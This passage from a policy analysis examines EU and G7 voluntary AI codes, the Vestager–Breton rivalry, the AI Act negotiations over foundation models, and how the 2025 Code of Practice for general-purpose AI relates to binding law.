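The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, answered the Commission's survey and found the code too modest. In *DIGITAL SME responds to G7 survey on Code of Conduct* (2023), the Alliance welcomed the actions on incident reporting and data protection but wanted duties to rise with a company's size, so that global developers would face more scrutiny and do a proportional share of the work.

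It argued mainly that developers of general-purpose AI models make no legally binding commitments about quality in their contracts and disclaim liability for damage, which leaves firms further down the chain to check the models and bear the risk. For example, a company with ten employees might build a customer service tool on a large developer's model. If the model leaks a customer's data, the customer will complain to the small company, which can't inspect the model to prevent the leak and may have no way under its contract to recover the cost from the developer.

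The G7 code deals with half of this problem. Its third action is for developers to publish reports clear enough for the businesses that use their models to understand the models' output and limits. That would help the small company choose a model and test its tool. It would not change who pays when something goes wrong, and a voluntary code could not easily do so, since liability depends on contracts and law.

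### Monitoring the code

When the leaders endorsed the code, the Commission said that the first signatories would follow "in the near future". The G7 then concentrated on reporting instead. It had promised in the code to develop monitoring tools, and in 2024, under Italy's presidency, it asked the OECD to design them. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* traces the request to a ministers' declaration in Trento that March. The leaders repeated the commitment at their summit in Apulia, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the developers that pledged to take part in the first round.

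The framework has the same weakness as the AI Pact's progress reports, because it covers only organisations that choose to apply the code and leaves out companies that ignore it. It may still be more useful than the Pact to someone interested in the most advanced models, because the G7 code deals almost entirely with those models and the Pact excludes them.

In 2024 the code had a chance of gaining some legal weight in Europe. *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed that the G7 work out the code in much more detail by February 2025. The EU could then have presumed that developers who followed it met the AI Act's standards for general-purpose AI models. This would have completed Vestager's plan, as the code would have served first as a stopgap and then as a way to comply with the Act.

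The EU wrote its own Code of Practice. Jordan Heiber of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that the draft diverged from the G7 code and went beyond the AI Act. Heiber also objected to lighter duties for smaller firms, arguing that safety should depend on what a system does, not who makes it. The DIGITAL SME Alliance took nearly the opposite position. A developer in Europe now has a legal reason to follow the Code of Practice but only a reputational reason to follow the G7 code.

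### The TTC and EU–US talks up to 2026

Vestager returned from leave and co-chaired the TTC's fifth ministerial meeting in Washington on 30 January 2024 (White House, *Readout of U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Fifth Ministerial Meeting*, 2024). The ministers met again in Leuven, Belgium, that April, their last meeting before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. After the Luleå meeting, Scott had wondered whether the TTC would outlast a change of American administration or be a four-year pet project. The TTC had no treaty behind it and depended on ministers' willingness to meet.

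By April 2025 the new administration was pressing the EU to drop its AI rulebook, according to Deccan Herald's *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that the State Department's Jacob Helberg told a think tank event in June 2026 that the administration opposed working with international governing bodies on any AI framework. He said it was still talking to allies about coordinated responses to certain national security threats. The code Blinken had described, open to all like-minded countries, would no longer fit that policy.

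The EU and the US are both working on the first action of the G7 code, testing models before release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now in charge of technology, told Axios in September 2026 (*EU tech chief*) that the EU was working on a framework for testing advanced models before release and was discussing it with partners in the G7. The Trump administration has a voluntary framework under which officials may get access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Sam Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model this way. The White House does not plan to publish its framework.

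## Were the two initiatives rivals, and could voluntary rules have weakened the law?

On 5 June 2023 a journalist asked Vestager whether commissioners were competing over "who owns the narrative" on AI. She replied, "I think competition is good," and added that it kept everyone on their toes. She was also the competition commissioner, as Newman noted, so the answer was probably partly a joke.

### The evidence of rivalry

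The timing suggests some rivalry. Vestager told reporters on 23 May that she wanted to agree on minimum standards with the United States, Breton announced the AI Pact the next day, and Vestager announced the transatlantic code a week after that. Foo Yun Chee of Reuters covered Vestager's remarks and the AI Pact in the same story.

The commissioners also approached the same people. Breton met Pichai and then Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also spoke on Vestager's panel in Luleå. Vestager met Pichai separately and tweeted afterwards that "we need voluntary agreement on universal rules" for AI, according to PYMNTS. The head of an AI company could therefore hear from two commissioners, within about a week, about two voluntary texts that had not yet been written.

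In June, the EU news site Euractiv reported on the initiatives under the headline "EU leaders race over outreach initiatives to anticipate AI rules". Digital Watch's *Competing initiatives to engage with industry players* also used the language of competition but described no quarrel. It called the Pact the "antechamber" of the AI Act and presented all the schemes as ways to get companies and partner countries ready for the law.

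In his television interview at the start of June, Breton said the transatlantic code was for countries that were behind, and that "the Americans are lagging behind on these issues". He said they should adopt the basic principles on which Europe had built its law. These remarks were tactless, given that Vestager needed American agreement, but they also gave her code a purpose that the Pact could not serve. They are therefore better evidence of condescension towards Washington than of hostility to Vestager.

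Vestager and Breton also spoke differently about outside influence on the AI Act. Vestager said on 5 June that the talks on the code would inform the negotiations on the law. Eight days later, Breton told the European Parliament that he would accept no interference in the EU's democratic process from international bodies, other countries or private interests. A code drafted with the United States and then taken to the G7 seems to fit that description. But the record of the debate, the European Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga* (2023) (Irish for "The Artificial Intelligence Act"), shows that he did not mention the code, and he may have been responding to Altman's recent threat to leave Europe. Vestager closed the debate for the Commission by saying that nothing could impede Parliament's position in the coming negotiations, and she offered Breton's help with them as well as her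 own. Breton may have meant his remark as a rebuke to her, but this is a guess.

### What separated the two schemes

Breton was in Luleå when Vestager announced the code. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) lists him among the participants, and Agence Europe (2023) reported that he met Blinken there and called for "global rules" on AI. His attendance is weak evidence against a serious rivalry, since his job covered most of what the meeting discussed. The design of the two schemes is better evidence.

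| | AI Pact | Transatlantic code |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | None; the Commission runs it | The United States, then the rest of the G7 |
| Addressee | Organisations preparing for the AI Act, from any country | Companies developing generative AI, in any like-minded country |
| Content | Pledges to start meeting particular requirements of the Act | General principles, mainly on transparency and risk assessment |
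| Link to the AI Act | Follows the final text and lapses as the duties apply | Separate from the Act; a stopgap that could also reach countries without such a law |
| Consequence of breach | No penalty, only possible bad publicity | No penalty in the announced plan or the later G7 code |

The code had a diplomatic purpose that the Pact lacked. Vestager hoped to bring in partners that, together with the G7 countries, have about a third of the world's population, according to Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023).

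This division of labour was less clear in May 2023 than it looks in the table. Both commissioners were responding to ChatGPT, and both mentioned labelling AI output. The overlap shrank later, when the Commission left general-purpose AI models out of the Pact's pledges and the G7 wrote a code almost entirely about them. Microsoft, for example, could then sign the Pact and report under the G7 code without conflict.

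The reports from 2023 describe the two commissioners competing for attention, but do not describe either one blocking the other's scheme or telling companies to avoid it. The commissioners could reasonably be called rivals, since both wanted credit for acting quickly on AI, but their schemes did not compete much.

### Did the commissioners disagree about AI?

Breton's and Vestager's public statements don't support the idea that their schemes reflected a deeper dispute over how dangerous AI was, with Breton thinking it harmless and Vestager thinking it an emergency.

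In the European Commission statement of 18 June, Breton said that "now is not the time to press the pause button". He compared AI to the car, which brought freedom, then accidents, then road safety rules. He argued that most applications carried no risk, but that a medical system that reads X-rays should need certification before use, much as a new car model does.

Jourová sounded more relaxed in October, a month after taking over digital policy. "There should not be paranoia in assessing the risks of AI," she told the Financial Times, according to PYMNTS's *EU Official*. She did not want legislators to classify uses as high-risk before they seemed so, and preferred to add them later if problems appeared. IAPP's *Jourová discusses 'high-risk' label under EU AI Act* linked the remark to the definition of high-risk systems, which Parliament and the governments were then negotiating.

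Breton was therefore talking about whether companies should stop developing AI, and Jourová about how many uses the law should cover, and the two views are compatible. Vestager took a similar position, telling Parliament that AI was too important to leave unregulated and "too important to badly regulate". All three supported a law with stricter rules for riskier uses. Jourová may have wanted a shorter list of high-risk uses than some of her colleagues, but this had little to do with the code she had inherited, which covered developers of advanced models and not, say, employers who use AI to sort job applications.

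### How a promise could displace a law

The more serious worry about the two schemes was that they might weaken the AI Act, even if nobody intended it. If large developers promise to test their models, a government that dislikes regulation can argue that the problem is under control and that a legal duty would only add costs. If legislators then drop the duty, the companies can later drop the promise, and no law would stop them.

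Voluntary rules could have weakened the law only if companies' promises existed while legislators could still change it, and someone with influence over the text used those promises as an argument. Many companies preferred nonbinding codes because these left them more room to move fast, according to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*.

In the debate of 13 June, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, supported both the AI Pact and the code of conduct, on condition that nobody tried to use them in place of binding rules. A week later he said Parliament would watch both schemes to make sure they "do not have a problematic impact" on its work, Mangin reports in *‘AI Act’, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue*. His binding alternative was to apply parts of the law early, perhaps the rules on generative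 AI. The legislators eventually did something similar by making the duties for general-purpose AI models apply a year before the Act's original general application date.

Breton told Parliament that the Pact was not meant to call the negotiations into question or even to anticipate their result, and that companies would start preparing once legislators had adopted the law. This was a good safeguard, because a company can't trade a pledge for a weaker law once the law is final. The transatlantic code had no such protection, because Vestager wanted it finished while the negotiations were still going on.

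Part of the case for voluntary rules is speed. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in Luleå that if governments and companies could work together voluntarily, "then we'll all move faster". That argument would be self-serving if it meant replacing the law. Amodei's case for developing tests first is more useful, because companies that try out tests before a law applies can give regulators tests to require.

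Both arguments can be right, because early voluntary commitments are useful for working out methods but become dangerous when someone uses them to argue against any legal duty.

### The fight over foundation models

In November 2023 three governments made an offer of roughly this kind. Parliament had added legal duties for developers of foundation models, the usual term then for general-purpose AI models. Dragoş Tudorache, the other lead negotiator, had told the June debate that "hoping that companies will self-regulate is not enough". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, had praised the text for limiting large models by law instead of leaving them to self-regulation.

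France, Germany and Italy wanted what they called "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document that describes what a model can do, where it fails and how the developer tested it. A supervisory body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, so a developer that published a vague or misleading card would face complaints and perhaps a request to improve it, but no fine. Governments could add sanctions later if companies broke the code.

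The three governments also objected to strict rules that covered only the largest developers, most of them American. According to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023), they feared that such rules would seem to favour smaller European companies but would reduce trust in them. A hospital might prefer an American model with legal safety duties to a French model without them. This is a sensible argument for applying the same rules to everyone, but it doesn't explain why those rules should lack sanctions. France and Germany also had young companies that developed such models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both stood to gain from lighter rules.

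Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting on 10 November because of the governments' resistance, and for a few weeks it was unclear whether the AI Act would pass. The deal of 9 December gave Parliament most of what it wanted on this point by making the developers' duties binding, with fines for violations. The text kept codes as a way to comply with these duties, not to replace them.

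Neither the AI Pact nor Vestager's two-page draft seems to have played any part in the three governments' case. But the governments suggested that their codes could follow the principles the G7 had agreed in the Hiroshima process. European Newsroom's *The future of AI* (2023) reported that the G7 endorsed its code in the same week that ministers from the three countries met in Rome to discuss AI. The European Commission had presented the G7 texts as a complement to the binding law, but within three weeks the three governments, all G7 members, were using them to argue for fewer binding rules.

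Benifei's warning was partly justified, because the project Vestager had started in Luleå ended up supporting the case for self-regulation, though only indirectly. But the G7 had begun its talks before she announced her code and would probably have produced some principles without it. The governments also had their own reasons to resist the duties, and they eventually lost.

The Pact came closer to affecting the law through the feedback its pledgers gave for the Digital Omnibus. At most, that feedback added to the complaints about late standards. Legislators did postpone the high-risk duties, but they did not argue that early volunteers had made those duties less urgent.

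### The Code of Practice as a test

The compromise of December 2023 led to the Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but they must meet the underlying legal duties either way.

This arrangement is common in European product law, and Zenner's *The AI Act* describes the Act as a special type of product safety law. Legislators decide what a product must achieve, and technical standards give companies a recognised way to achieve it. A toy manufacturer can follow the standard or prove the toy's safety in another way. The Code of Practice plays a similar role for AI models while formal standards are missing. If a developer signs, the AI Office mainly checks whether it follows the code. A developer that doesn't sign has to explain how its own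 methods satisfy the law and should expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Anthropic and Mistral had stayed out of the AI Pact, so voluntary texts seem to attract more leading developers when they help them meet a legal duty than when they mainly offer publicity.

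Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. That spring, the Trump administration had objected to a draft of the code and pressed the EU to drop the "rulebook". Meta must still comply with the Act, but by refusing to sign, it gave up the easier way of showing that it does.

Other critics thought the code demanded too little. In March 2025 negotiators of the AI Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, that a draft had made it "entirely voluntary" for developers to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. "This was never the intention of the trilogue agreement," they wrote in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), referring to the deal between Parliament and the governments. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom,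 left the consultations over what it called the "exorbitant weight of industry", according to De La Feld (2025).

The negotiators had found a subtler danger than the one Benifei described in 2023. The code sets out what the Act's duty to assess "systemic risks" means in practice. If the code makes a risk optional, a developer can ignore that risk and still claim to have followed the approved method, which narrows the duty without any change to the law.

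The final version partly met the objection. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have much more discretion over them. Benifei and Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's monitoring of the Act, accepted the result. They acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting and warned developers against merely symbolic adherence, as reported in CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. The French Senate still had concerns about the code, and the European Commission (2025) replied to them that August.

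Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that the controversy would continue as many countries moved away from strict AI regulation, but said that others could learn from the European rules. How much they can learn depends largely on enforcement. In Tech Policy Press' podcast transcript *How the EU’s Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, a guest pointed out that the Commission had not enforced its other digital laws very forcefully. If companies expect the same again, they risk little by staying out of the code.

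The AI Office has had enforcement powers over signatories and non-signatories for only four months, too short a time for a disputed fine to go through the EU's courts. Until one does, nobody can be sure whether judges would accept the code's list of risks as a full reading of the law or agree with the negotiators who thought an earlier draft too narrow.
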